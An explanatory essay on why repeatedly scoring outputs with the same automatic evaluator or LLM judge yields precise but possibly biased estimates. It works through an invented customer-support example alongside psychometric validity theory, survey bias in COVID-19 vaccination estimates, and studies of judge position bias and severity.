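# Why repeating the same automatic evaluator on fresh samples cannot establish that it measures the intended outcome

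## What an automatic evaluator reports and what it is meant to report

An automatic evaluator is any procedure that scores an AI system's outputs without a person. It may be a test suite that runs a program and counts the tests it passes, a reward model (a network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer), or a judge (a language model prompted to score or compare outputs). Developers use the score as a substitute for the results they care about because human assessment is slow and expensive, and because many of those results appear only days or months after the output.

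A company's support assistant, System A, answers customers in writing. A judge reads each exchange and marks the reply "resolved" or "not resolved". The company wants to know whether the reply has solved the customer's problem a week later, which the exchange does not show. That result is the target outcome, which the score is meant to represent. The case and its numbers are invented so the reader can see both the outcome and the verdict, whereas a real company would usually see only the verdict.

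Suppose System A solves 60 per cent of the problems that customers bring to it, a true rate of 0.60. The judge's sensitivity, the share of truly good replies that it labels correctly, is 0.90. Its specificity, the share of truly bad replies that it labels correctly, is 0.70, which means that it passes 30 per cent of the replies that left the customer stuck. Out of 1,000 replies, on average:

| | Judge: "resolved" | Judge: "not resolved" | Total |
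|---|---|---|---|
| Problem solved a week later | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Problem not solved | 120 | 280 | 400 |
| Total | 660 | 340 | 1,000 |

The judge's long-run pass rate is therefore 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.66, six points above the truth.

The judge mislabels 180 of every 1,000 replies but overstates the number of solved problems by only 60, because it wrongly passes 120 replies and wrongly fails 60. The size of the overstatement depends on the system as well as the judge, so the judge is not six points too generous for every system. With the same sensitivity and specificity, a system that solved 20 per cent of problems would get a pass rate of 0.42, and one that solved 90 per cent would get 0.84, which is too low. At a true rate of 0.75, the two kinds of mistake balance and the pass rate is exactly right, although the judge still mislabels 15 per cent of the replies.

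### Outcomes and constructs

Psychologists have long used tests to predict results other than the test score itself. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, call the result a tester wants to predict the criterion. If the criterion is measured some time after the test, the tester is studying predictive validity; if both are measured at about the same time, the tester is studying concurrent validity. In their example, an employer tests how well workers manipulate blocks only because the score may predict something else he cares about. Similarly, the support company values a mark of "resolved" only as a sign of what the customer will find a week later.

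Many evaluators' scores are instead supposed to represent a quality such as helpfulness, honesty or good writing. No single observation settles whether a reply is helpful, and a quality of this sort is called a construct. Cronbach and Meehl used the term for attributes of people that an investigator postulates and assumes are reflected in test performance, but the idea applies fairly easily to replies.

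Claiming that a test predicts an outcome requires different evidence from claiming that it measures an underlying trait. In one of Cronbach and Meehl's examples, a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The coefficient and the conditions of the study completely describe the test's validity as a predictor of sweating. The claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety needs a pattern of further findings, including low correlations where the theory predicts no relationship, because the test might instead measure something else, such as academic ambition.

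The measure used to check a test of a construct can also be as weak as the test itself. Cronbach and Meehl imagine checking a supposed sign of "compulsive rigidity" against psychiatrists' ratings, and they point out that a psychiatrist too sees only a small and haphazard part of a patient's behaviour. Human ratings of helpfulness can be just as weak a check on a judge's ratings, so if the two disagree, the disagreement alone does not show which is wrong. Whether a problem was solved is easier to settle. If the judge marks a reply "resolved" and the customer's printer still does not print, the company will side with the customer, which is why the running example uses an outcome. The company could easily relabel its pass rate "helpfulness", but it would then lose this advantage.

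### Random and systematic error

The error in a score has a random part, which varies between repeated measurements and averages out, and a systematic part, or bias, which recurs. The JCGM, the international committee that maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines systematic error as the component that stays constant or varies predictably in replicate measurements. The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry's *systematic error* entry defines it as the mean of infinitely many measurements under the same conditions, minus the true value. For the judge's estimate of System A's success rate, that is 0.66 − 0.60, or +0.06.

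The same split applies to a single reply. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so a judge may give different verdicts on the same text. Say that on one particular reply it returns "resolved" eight times in ten, and that this customer's problem came back after two days. Count "resolved" as 1 and "not resolved" as 0, and write *m* for the judge's average verdict on the reply, here 0.8. Then

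score − outcome = (score − *m*) + (*m* − outcome).

The first bracket is the random error. It averages to zero over many repeat scores, because *m* is defined as their average. The second bracket is 0.8 − 0 = 0.8, which does not depend on the number of repetitions. Ten thousand more verdicts on this reply would show very precisely that the judge passes it 80 per cent of the time, but the problem would still be unsolved.

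Over many different replies, the second bracket averages +0.06. It is positive for wrongful passes and negative for wrongful failures, so it would average zero only if the judge's mistakes happened to balance, and nothing in the way a company obtains a judge makes that likely. The JCGM also notes in its definition that the causes of systematic error may be known or unknown, and that a correction can compensate for an error whose size is known. The company does not know the size of its judge's error and would need outputs with known outcomes to find it.

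### Two kinds of repetition

Reliability is how closely an evaluator's scores agree when the evaluation is repeated. The California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which condenses the American testing profession's code, defines it as the consistency of measurements when the testing procedure is repeated on a population. For an automatic evaluator, "repeated" can mean two things.

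The company may collect repeat scores by running the judge again on replies it has already scored. Suppose it runs the judge twenty times on each of 200 replies from one week. The average might settle at 0.68 because that week's customers happened to bring slightly easier problems. Repeat scores reduce the uncertainty from the judge's inconsistency, so they give a more precise estimate of its average verdict on those 200 replies. If the judge always returns the same verdict on the same text, repeat scores add no information.

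The company may instead draw fresh samples, which are new replies from the same stream of customers that the judge has not scored before. This reduces the uncertainty about whether the first 200 replies were typical. The easy week makes up a smaller share of the sample, and the judge's inconsistency affects the average less because each new verdict has its own random error. The average moves towards 0.66.

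Fresh samples are stronger evidence for some purposes, such as checking whether a good result on the first 200 replies was luck. But although each batch involves real customers with real problems, the company records only the judge's verdicts on the replies they received. Even after fifty batches, it has not observed whether any of the new customers' problems went away. Scoring fresh samples gives an increasingly precise estimate of the judge's 0.66, while rescoring the same replies helps estimate only the judge's average on those replies. Neither procedure estimates the 0.60, which is the figure in question.

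Reliability still matters. A judge whose verdicts were random could not track anything, and anyone acting on a single verdict needs to know how often a second run would reverse it. But high reliability is not by itself evidence of accuracy. Cronbach and Meehl say that stability over time may support or count against an interpretation, depending on what the theory of the construct predicts. For example, the company might ship a software update that stops System A's recommended fix for a common fault from working. The replies would read exactly as before, so the judge would keep passing them, and a pass rate that held at 0.66 through that month would be a sign of trouble.

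In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to measure steadiness and responsiveness separately. They asked judges whether scientific claims overreached their evidence, then edited the claims in two ways. Some edits changed only the wording or layout and left the correct verdict the same. Others changed the correct verdict, for example by widening the population a claim covered or deleting a hedge. Human annotators, rather than a model, determined the direction of each of these changes. The study covered seven judges and four domains, and each judge was set to be at least 90 per cent steady under the edits to wording or layout. Verdicts stayed the same 94.5 per cent of the time under those edits and changed 31.9 per cent of the time under the edits that should have changed them.

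Those figures concern one construct and deliberately small edits, so they don't estimate how well a judge would do on support replies. The accompanying proof is elementary but more general. It shows that either rate can take any value regardless of the other, so a perfectly steady judge can still miss any share of real changes. At the extreme, a judge that returns "resolved" for everything has perfect reliability, a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, and it gives System A a pass rate of 100 per cent in every sample.

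### Validity belongs to an interpretation

Validity is how far the scores support the claim that they measure the target outcome or construct. It is not a fixed property of the evaluator. Cronbach and Meehl thought it naive to ask simply whether a test "is valid": "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Forty years later, Messick made the same idea central to *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, where he attached validity to the meaning of the scores and to the actions that people base on that meaning. He used "score" broadly enough to cover ratings and judgments of performance, which would include an automatic judge's verdicts.

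In the running example, the 0.66 means that the judge passes about two thirds of System A's replies, and repetition is the right way to support that reading. Read as the share of customers' problems that System A solves, the same number is off by six points. How much this matters depends on how the judge is used. A manager who only wanted to know whether the assistant succeeds more than half the time would draw a true conclusion, though the pass rate alone could not have established it. If the company automatically closed tickets whenever the judge returned "resolved", it would close 660 in every 1,000, including 120 from customers who still had their problem. Whether that is tolerable depends on what happens to those customers.

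Chen and colleagues mention a rival view, held by some theorists, that an instrument is valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure causes the score. Rerunning an evaluator doesn't establish validity on this view either, because it doesn't show what caused the first verdict.

Messick also described two ways in which scores go wrong. An assessment may be too narrow and leave out part of what it is supposed to capture. The judge reads the exchange but never sees the customer's machine, so it has no evidence of anything that affects the outcome after the last message. An assessment may also be too broad and respond to irrelevant features. Messick called the resulting spread in scores "excess reliable variance", where "reliable" means that the contamination recurs at every repetition. He distinguished irrelevant features that make a task too easy from those that make it too hard. The judge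 might pass a useless reply because it has a confident tone and a tidy list of steps, which lowers specificity, or fail a reply that worked because it was curt, which lowers sensitivity.

The educational theorist Michael Kane proposed writing out the chain of reasoning from a performance to a decision, so that each link can be checked separately. Brennan (2013), in *Commentary on “Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores”*, names the links as scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision rules. In the company's case, scoring turns a reply into a verdict. Generalization goes from the verdicts on 200 replies to the verdicts the judge would give on all replies. Extrapolation goes from the judge's verdicts to solved problems, and a decision rule turns the estimated success rate into a choice, such as whether to keep System A. Repeat scores and fresh samples are both evidence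 about generalization. Adding more batches does not strengthen a weak extrapolation. The most direct way to test the extrapolation is to check with some of the customers a week later whether their problems are gone.

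## What more scores from one evaluator settle and what they leave open

System A's pass rate in any one batch differs from its true success rate for several reasons, some to do with the batch and some with the judge. Further scoring reduces only some of these errors.

### The parts of the error

A single score differs from the outcome by a random error and a repeatable one. The repeatable error splits further once the judge scores more than one system. For one verdict on one reply,

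score = outcome + *a* + *b* + *c* + *e*.

The judge's overall offset, *a*, is the average amount by which its scores exceed the outcomes across all the systems the company might test. Its repeatable error on one system, *b*, is how much further its scores exceed the outcomes for that system than for the average system. Its repeatable error on one reply, *c*, averages zero over all the replies the system might give. Repetition noise, *e*, averages zero over repeat scores of the same reply.

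For System A, *a* + *b* = 0.06. The reply that the judge passes eight times in ten, although the customer's problem came back, has a repeatable error of 0.8, so *c* accounts for the remaining 0.74.

The company needs other systems to separate *a* from *b*. Suppose System B solves only 55 per cent of problems but writes more confidently, so the judge passes half of its useless replies instead of 30 per cent. If the sensitivity is still 0.90, System B's pass rate is 0.55 × 0.90 + 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.72, which is 17 points too high. With only these two systems, the offset *a* would be 0.115, and *b* would be −0.055 for System A and +0.055 for System B. Subtracting one pass rate from the other cancels *a* but not *b*. System B's pass rate is therefore six points higher than System A's, although its solve rate is five points lower. With 1,000 replies from each system, that six-point lead is about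 three standard errors, so System B would score higher in almost every such comparison.

A further error comes from the choice of replies, as in the easy week of the previous section. Suppose the company draws *n* replies independently and the judge scores each of them *k* times. Then

variance of the average score = *V*/*n* + *W*/(*nk*).

As in the previous section, *m* is the judge's long-run average verdict on a reply. *V* is the variance of *m* across replies, and *W* is the average variance of a single verdict around *m*. Chance in which replies are drawn and the judge's repeatable errors on particular replies both contribute to *V*, and the company cannot separate these two contributions without knowing the outcomes.

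| Part of the error | Shrinks with more repeats (*k*)? | Shrinks with more replies (*n*)? |
|---|---|---|
| Overall offset, *a* | No | No |
| Repeatable error on the system, *b* | No | No |
| Repeatable error on particular replies, *c* | No | Yes |
| Which replies the company happened to draw | No | Yes |
| Repetition noise, *e* | Yes | Yes |

The offset and the system error, *a* and *b*, do not appear in the variance because the variance measures spread around the value the procedure converges to, here 0.66, which already includes them. The mean squared error, the average squared distance from the true rate, includes both and equals (*a* + *b*)² + *V*/*n* + *W*/(*nk*).

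In the previous section, the company ran its judge twenty times on each of 200 replies. A single verdict that passes 66 per cent of the time has a variance of 0.66 × 0.34 = 0.2244. Suppose 60 per cent of this is *V* and the rest is *W*. Scoring each of the 200 replies once gives a 95 per cent interval of about ±0.066, and scoring each twenty times narrows it to ±0.052. Even unlimited repeats would leave it at ±0.051, because *V*/*n* does not depend on *k*. If the company used the same number of verdicts to score 4,000 fresh replies once each, the interval would be ±0.015. Scoring fresh replies is better unless they are expensive to obtain or the company needs a dependable verdict on each one. On average, all of these intervals centre on the judge's pass rate.

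The offset becomes visible when the outcome is known. In *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation*, Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026) used the language model GPT-4.1 to predict the rating from 0 to 10 that each of about 10,000 baseball fans had given a game, based on what the fan wrote about it. They did this three times. The predictions were identical across runs for 87 per cent of the fans, and in every run the average prediction was 0.96 points below the average rating. Hong and colleagues, who work for a company that analyses such text, interpret the gap as a real difference between what people write about and how they rate a day out. They may well be right, at least in part, but a fourth run would not help decide between their interpretation and ordinary error.

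### Generalizability theory

Cronbach and colleagues later developed a general method for this accounting, which they published in 1972 as generalizability theory. Classical test theory combines all error into one term. Generalizability theory gives each source of variation, such as raters, test items or occasions, its own variance component (*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, 2025). A researcher first runs a "G-study" to estimate the components and then a "D-study", which uses them to predict how precise a planned evaluation would be.

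The textbook chapter Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* gives the D-study formula for ranking AI systems that several raters score on several items. Apart from real differences between the systems, the variance is

*V*(system × item)/items + *V*(system × rater)/raters + *V*(remainder)/(items × raters).

The middle term covers raters who favour particular systems, the *b* of the running example, and is divided by the number of raters. With one judge the divisor is 1, so the term stays the same size however many replies that judge scores. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) draws the same conclusion for benchmarks that language models score, and calls running more items "futile" against this component. Estimating the size of the component for a given judge takes more than one judge.

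The formula can count only the variation that a study includes. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) applies the method to designs that vary the items, the wording of the judge's prompt and the number of repeat runs. With an automatic evaluator, a study can vary all three by paying for extra calls, and the resulting confidence interval reflects all the sources of variance it has identified. If the support company always uses the same prompt, the effect of its wording is part of *a* and *b*, and no amount of scoring with that prompt will reveal it. Rotating among ten wordings would make some of that error visible as variance, but a leniency common to all ten would remain hidden. The Stanford chapter notes that two judges can also share a bias, so their agreement does not rule it out.

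### A narrower interval around the wrong number

Suppose the company scores each reply once and reports the pass rate with the usual 95 per cent confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on either side. The true success rate is still 0.60 and the judge's long-run pass rate is 0.66.

| Fresh replies scored | Half-width of the interval | Typical interval | Chance that it contains 0.66 | Chance that it contains 0.60 |
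|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.093 | 0.567 to 0.753 | 95% | about 75% |
| 1,000 | 0.029 | 0.631 to 0.689 | 95% | about 2% |
| 10,000 | 0.009 | 0.651 to 0.669 | 95% | almost 0 |

The last column depends on how large the bias is relative to the standard error. With 100 replies, the standard error is 0.047, so the true rate of 0.60 is about 1.27 standard errors below the judge's long-run pass rate of 0.66. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors below the batch's pass rate, so it misses 0.60 only if the batch's rate is more than about 0.69 standard errors above 0.66, which happens roughly a quarter of the time. With 1,000 replies, the standard error is 0.015 and the true rate is four standard errors below 0.66. The interval then contains 0.60 only if the batch's rate is at least about two standard errors below 0.66, which happens in about one in fifty batches. With 10,000 replies, the true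 rate is nearly 13 standard errors below 0.66.

The interval is valid for the judge's pass rate and misleads only when someone labels it "share of problems solved". Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, note that existing frameworks for computing error bars on language-model evaluations assume that the evaluator's labels are true. The batch of 100 does better only because its interval is wide enough to cover a six-point bias most of the time. An analyst who collected a hundred times more verdicts to reduce this uncertainty would get a narrower interval that almost certainly misses the true share of customers' problems solved.

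### Three worlds with the same scores

A short proof shows that the company could not detect the bias by statistical analysis of the verdicts, however many it collected.

In general form, the calculation that gave System A's pass rate of 0.66 is

pass rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Lee and colleagues use the same identity. It is one equation with three unknowns. Here are three ways to satisfy it, shown for 1,000 replies:

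| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Specificity | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Judge passes, problem solved | 540 | 360 | 640 |
| Judge passes, problem not solved | 120 | 300 | 20 |
| Judge fails, problem solved | 60 | 40 | 160 |
| Judge fails, problem not solved | 280 | 300 | 180 |
| Total passes | 660 | 660 | 660 |

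In all three worlds, the evaluator marks a fresh reply "resolved" with probability 0.66, independently of its other verdicts. Any particular record of *n* verdicts with *x* passes therefore has the same probability in each world, 0.66^*x* × 0.34^(*n* − *x*), so no record is evidence for one world over another. A manager who began by thinking World 1 five times as likely as World 2 should still think so after seeing any number of verdicts.

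Scoring the same replies again also doesn't show whether the judge measures the intended outcome. A perfectly consistent judge will return the same scores, while an inconsistent one will show which replies its scores vary on. In either case, the company still has no outcomes to compare with the scores. Some statistical models infer error rates from the agreement of several evaluators, but they rely on assumptions about how the evaluators' mistakes are related, and a single judge's mistakes recur from run to run.

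The three worlds are only examples. With no restriction on the judge's accuracy, a pass rate of 0.66 is compatible with every true rate from 0 to 1. If no problem was solved, a specificity of 0.34 would produce it, and if every problem was solved, a sensitivity of 0.66 would. Even if the company knew that its judge was right at least 80 per cent of the time on good replies and at least 80 per cent on bad ones, the true rate could still be anything from 0.575 to 0.825, however many verdicts it collected. To narrow that range, the company would need better information about the judge's accuracy, which more verdicts do not supply.

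Checking a few outcomes would help distinguish the worlds. In World 1, 82 per cent of the replies that the judge passes solved the problem, compared with 55 per cent in World 2 and 97 per cent in World 3. If the company followed up twenty passed replies chosen at random, it could expect to find about 16 solved problems in World 1, 11 in World 2 or 19 in World 3. Twenty follow-ups would not settle every case, but they would give some evidence about which world the company is in, while ten billion verdicts from the judge would give none.

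### Millions of answers about vaccination

Biases of this kind usually go unnoticed because nobody knows the true figure. During the US COVID-19 vaccination campaign, however, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted first doses while several surveys asked adults whether they had received one. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) compared the surveys with the count.

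The largest survey, run by Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi Group with Facebook, collected about 250,000 responses a week. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey collected about 75,000 every two weeks. In May 2021 the Facebook survey overestimated the share of vaccinated adults by 17 percentage points and the Census survey by 14. Bradley and colleagues allowed for a possible 5 per cent error in the official count, which gave ranges of 14 to 20 points for the Facebook survey and 11 to 17 for the Census survey. An Axios-Ipsos poll with about 1,000 respondents per wave was about four points too high by the middle of May. Its 95 per cent intervals contained the official figure in ten of its eleven waves. The Facebook survey's intervals were too narrow to see on the published chart.

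These surveys also took large samples repeatedly. The Facebook survey collected more than 4.5 million responses in 19 waves between January and May, and it persistently overestimated uptake. Repeating the survey did not correct the error, which grew from a few percentage points to 17 over those months.

Bradley and colleagues express the loss of accuracy as an effective sample size, the size of a simple random sample that would give the same mean squared error. In April 2021 the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses had an effective sample size of less than 10. The same measure applies to the support company's judge. An estimate from *N* randomly chosen customers who correctly report whether their problem was solved has a mean squared error of 0.24/*N*. By this measure, 100 verdicts from the judge are equivalent to about 41 customer reports, 1,000 to about 63 and 10,000 to about 66.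 The effective sample size never reaches 67, because more verdicts reduce the variance but leave the squared bias of 0.0036 unchanged.

The bias in the surveys came mainly from who answered, whereas the company's bias comes from how the judge scores. Adults with no more than a high-school education made up 39 per cent of the population but only 21 per cent of the Facebook sample, even after weighting, and respondents with less education were less likely to be vaccinated. Education can't be the whole explanation, since the Census survey weighted its answers by education and race and was still more than ten points too high in late May. The gap between the surveys and the official count also includes the effect of any false or mistaken answers, so it doesn't isolate the effect of who answered. Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, a reply from the Facebook survey's operators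 to an earlier version of the study, suggest that the wording of the question may have mattered, for example if people were reluctant to admit that they were unvaccinated. The mathematics of a large sample with a recurring error is the same whatever causes the error, but the remedies differ. Better recruitment would have helped the surveys, but the company's replies are already representative, so it would have to correct or replace its judge.

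Size did not create the bias, since two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys that Bradley and colleagues examined also missed the official figure. Such errors can run in either direction. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with official vaccination rates for people aged 18 to 59. In 29 of them, the deviation was too large for sampling error to explain. Of those 29 estimates, 24 were too high and five were too low.

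Reinhart and Tibshirani accept that the Facebook survey overestimated vaccination, but object that it was built to detect changes over time and differences between places. A survey with a biased average can still do that if the bias stays roughly constant. By early May, the survey's ranking of the states had a correlation of about 0.8 with the official ranking (on Kendall's measure, which compares the order of pairs). The objection also applies to automatic evaluators, since a developer often wants to know only whether a new version is better than the old one.

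A constant evaluator does not guarantee a constant bias. Reinhart and Tibshirani give a simplified example with two equal groups, one of which is half as likely as the other to be vaccinated and a quarter as likely to respond. With both ratios fixed, the survey would report 18 per cent when 15 per cent of the population has been vaccinated, and 72 per cent when 60 per cent has. The bias grows from 3 points to 12 without any change in how willing people are to respond. The real surveys also overstated how fast vaccination was rising.

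The support company's judge has the opposite distortion. With its sensitivity and specificity fixed at 0.90 and 0.70, every ten-point rise in the true rate raises the pass rate by only six points. An improvement from 0.60 to 0.70 would appear as one from 0.66 to 0.72, so the company would correctly see an improvement but underestimate its size. If the new version also changed the judge's error rates, as System B's confident style does, the company could even mistake the direction of the change. It cannot tell from the verdicts alone which of these has happened.

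### What repetition can improve

The errors discussed so far concern averages. But many uses of an evaluator depend on telling good replies from bad ones, such as when a company sends the lowest-scoring replies to a human agent. Repeat scores help with this, up to a limit.

Suppose the company has a second judge that rates each reply from 0 to 10, and averages *k* ratings per reply. The averaged rating consists of the judge's long-run rating for the reply plus noise with variance *W*/*k*. The noise has no relation to whether the problem was solved, so it adds to the spread of the ratings without adding to their covariance with the outcome. It follows that

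*r*(*k*) = *r*(∞) × √reliability(*k*),

where *r*(*k*) is the correlation between the averaged rating and the outcome, and *r*(∞) is the correlation that would remain if all repetition noise were gone. Reliability(*k*) is the share of the averaged rating's variance that comes from stable differences between replies, *V*/(*V* + *W*/*k*). In terms of the reliability of a single score, written ρ, this is the Spearman–Brown formula:

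reliability(*k*) = *k*ρ / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ).

Psychologists usually apply the Spearman-Brown formula to the length of a test. In an example from the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter, a 50-item benchmark with a reliability of 0.80 would reach 0.89 at 100 items and 0.94 at 200.

Suppose single ratings from the second judge have a reliability of 0.60 and a correlation of 0.46 with the outcome. Averaging four of them raises the reliability to 2.4/2.8, or 0.86, and the correlation to 0.55. Ten ratings give a correlation of about 0.57, and infinitely many give 0.59, so most of the possible improvement comes from the first few repeats. The judge's repeatable errors on particular replies account for the remaining gap between 0.59 and 1. Adding the same offset to every rating leaves the correlation unchanged, so a judge with a high correlation can still overstate the success rate.

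The company can estimate the reliability from repeat scores alone, then use the formula to calculate how much averaging more ratings could raise their correlation with solved problems. At a reliability of 0.60, averaging can multiply that correlation by at most 1/√0.60, or about 1.29. But the company can't estimate the correlation itself from repeat scores. If the judge's ratings had no relation to solved problems, the correlation would stay at zero however many ratings the company averaged.

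In the same formula, *r*(∞) cannot exceed 1, so the correlation of a single score with any outcome cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. If a judge has a reliability of 0.25, its single scores can correlate at most 0.50 with any outcome, and the company can discover this without following up any customers. Repetition can therefore show that an evaluator is unfit for use on single replies, but not that it is fit.

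Some judges in use have been unstable enough for this to matter. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three openly available language models label machine-written summaries as consistent or inconsistent with their source articles. They ran each model three times on the same summaries, with identical prompts and settings. Each model's agreement with itself, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance), was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. On a harder task, choosing between two chatbots' conversations, even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3 per cent of the time. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about the consistency of current ones, but the test is easy to repeat on a newer judge.

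Haldar and Hockenmaier then compared the labels for the summaries with human labels, using balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity:

| Judge | One run, on average | Majority of three runs | Sampling switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Taking a majority of three runs raised accuracy by between 1.2 and 2.5 points. Switching off sampling, the random choice of words, makes a model return the same verdict every time. Accuracy did not improve in any of the three cases, and the losses of 0.2 to 0.7 points were no larger than the ordinary variation between single runs. Removing the inconsistency therefore seems to have left the models about as accurate as before, and Haldar and Hockenmaier's conclusion that accuracy suffered seems too strong.

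A majority vote also makes a judge's usual verdict more frequent, whether or not that verdict is correct. If the judge passes a useless reply eight times in ten, a majority of three runs passes it about nine times in ten. Voting improved accuracy on the summaries because, where the models' verdicts varied between runs, the usual verdict was right more often than wrong. On replies where the usual verdict was mostly wrong, voting would lower accuracy, and no one could tell from the votes alone.

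*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) recommends establishing that a judge is consistent before comparing it with human judgment. This order is sensible because the consistency test needs no human labels, and an inconsistent judge can be rejected without them. The paper then describes a reliability of 0.7 as meaning that 70 per cent of the variance "reflects true quality differences", which is easy to misread. With no human reference at that stage, "true quality" can only mean the quality the judge consistently assigns to each output, including any error it makes every time.

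Fresh samples can test whether a result depended on one set of items. Suppose System C beats System A by eight points on a test set of 200 replies from each. The standard error of that difference is nearly five points, so luck could easily account for much of it. System C's developers may also have adjusted its instructions while looking at the same 200 customer questions, so its lead might not extend to other questions. Testing both systems on several thousand new questions would expose either problem, even with only the judge's verdicts. If the lead persisted, the company could conclude that the judge passes more of System C's replies. It would still have to find out whether those replies passed because they solved more problems or because of how they were written.

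## Measured evaluators that are stable and biased

Several research groups have measured the repeatable errors of working evaluators. To do this, they had to compare the scores with something other than more scores collected the same way, such as an evaluator's verdicts when the same answers were shown in the opposite order, grades from trained people, or a programmer's reading of the code.

### Judges that favour one position

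Many judges compare two answers and pick the better one. One answer has to come first in the prompt, and some judges pick the answer in a particular position more often than its quality warrants. Researchers call this position bias.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges on three benchmarks that label the better answer in each pair. Two of the benchmarks are MT-Bench, where the label marks the answer experts preferred, and JudgeBench, where it marks the objectively correct answer.

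To measure stability, they gave 17 of the judges the same comparisons three to five times and calculated each judge's agreement with itself, using Krippendorff's alpha. To measure position bias, they showed every pair in both orders. Each answer then comes first once, so a judge that ignored the order would choose the first-placed answer exactly half the time. The bias is the distance from that half:

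position bias = |share of verdicts for the first-placed answer − 0.5|.

| Judge | Agreement with itself, MT-Bench | Position bias, MT-Bench | Verdicts that change when the order is swapped, MT-Bench | Correct on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 64.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% | 80.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 95.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.917 | 0.004 | 9.5% | 86.4% |

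Qwen 3 8B gave the most consistent verdicts across repeated runs of any judge on MT-Bench, but it also had the largest position bias. Someone who chose a judge by rerunning comparisons in a fixed order would have picked it over Kimi K2.5, which was less consistent but far more accurate on JudgeBench.

The two measures of bias in the table are not quite consistent. If there are no ties, a judge that changes its verdict on 18.9 per cent of pairs can have a position bias of at most half that, about 0.095. The published figure of 0.192 is twice as large, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's figure is also above its limit. Ties may explain this, or the published figures may be the difference between the two positions' shares, which would double them. The share of changed verdicts is easier to interpret and leads to the same conclusion about these two judges.

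Suppose the support company used a judge like Qwen 3 8B to compare System A with an equally good system, always putting System A's reply first. If the 18.9 per cent of verdicts that depend on the order all favoured the first reply and the rest split evenly, System A would win about 59 per cent of comparisons, and about the same share of the next batch. Repeating the comparisons in the original order would not reveal this bias, but swapping the order would, even if nobody knew which replies were better.

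All the judges ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's choice of words, so some of their self-agreement comes from that setting. Norman and colleagues also switched off or limited the step-by-step reasoning that some of the models normally do before answering, and the results might differ with full reasoning. Large position bias was not typical, since 12 of the 21 judges were below 0.05 and only the two in the table exceeded 0.10.

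More stable judges also tended to be somewhat more accurate. Across the 17 judges, the published figures for self-agreement and accuracy on JudgeBench have a correlation of about 0.3, or about 0.6 without Qwen 3 8B. A developer who used stability to predict accuracy would have done reasonably well with most of these judges but badly with the most stable one.

More recent models can also repeat a disputed verdict. *GREP* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) introduces an evaluator for computer-generated rooms and compares it with a simpler judge that saw one view of each room. On one pair of rooms, the simpler judge chose the same room in all three runs, while all five human annotators chose the other. The paper's own evaluator was fairly repeatable. When the language model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 12 rooms five times each, differences between runs made up only 8 per cent of the variance. A second model,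 Claude Fable 5, ranked six of those rooms in almost the same order but scored every one higher, by an average of 4.8 points out of 100, though with only six rooms that gap could be due to chance.

### Twelve judges marking the same essays

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), a much larger study published as a single-author preprint, found big differences in how harshly judges mark. Twelve judges each marked 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school examination three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Eleven of them also marked 1,400 English essays, in four sets with marks from two trained raters. The twelfth did not because its provider withdrew the author's access partway through the study.

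The author pre-registered the hypotheses and main analyses, which means fixing them before collecting the data, but the only evidence of the date is the author's own records. Each Brazilian essay has just one human mark, from public websites that correct practice essays, so these marks are a rough reference and should not be treated as the true marks.

Sunkavalli defines a judge's severity as how far its marks are, on average, above or below the human marks. The most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human marks, and the harshest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below, a spread of 219 points, or more than a fifth of the scale. Yet the two judges' marks correlated almost equally well with the human marks, at 0.50 and 0.53, and all twelve judges fell between 0.47 and 0.56. A school that chose its judge by correlation alone would not have detected the difference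 in severity.

Because every judge marked every essay three times, the audit could divide the variance of the marks by source, as in the generalizability studies of the previous section:

| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between essays, including their topics | 14,552 | 60.2% |
| Judge's overall severity | 4,048 | 16.7% |
| Judge's extra severity on particular topics | 245 | 1.0% |
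| Judge's repeatable disagreement on particular essays | 3,471 | 14.3% |
| Repetition | 1,877 | 7.8% |

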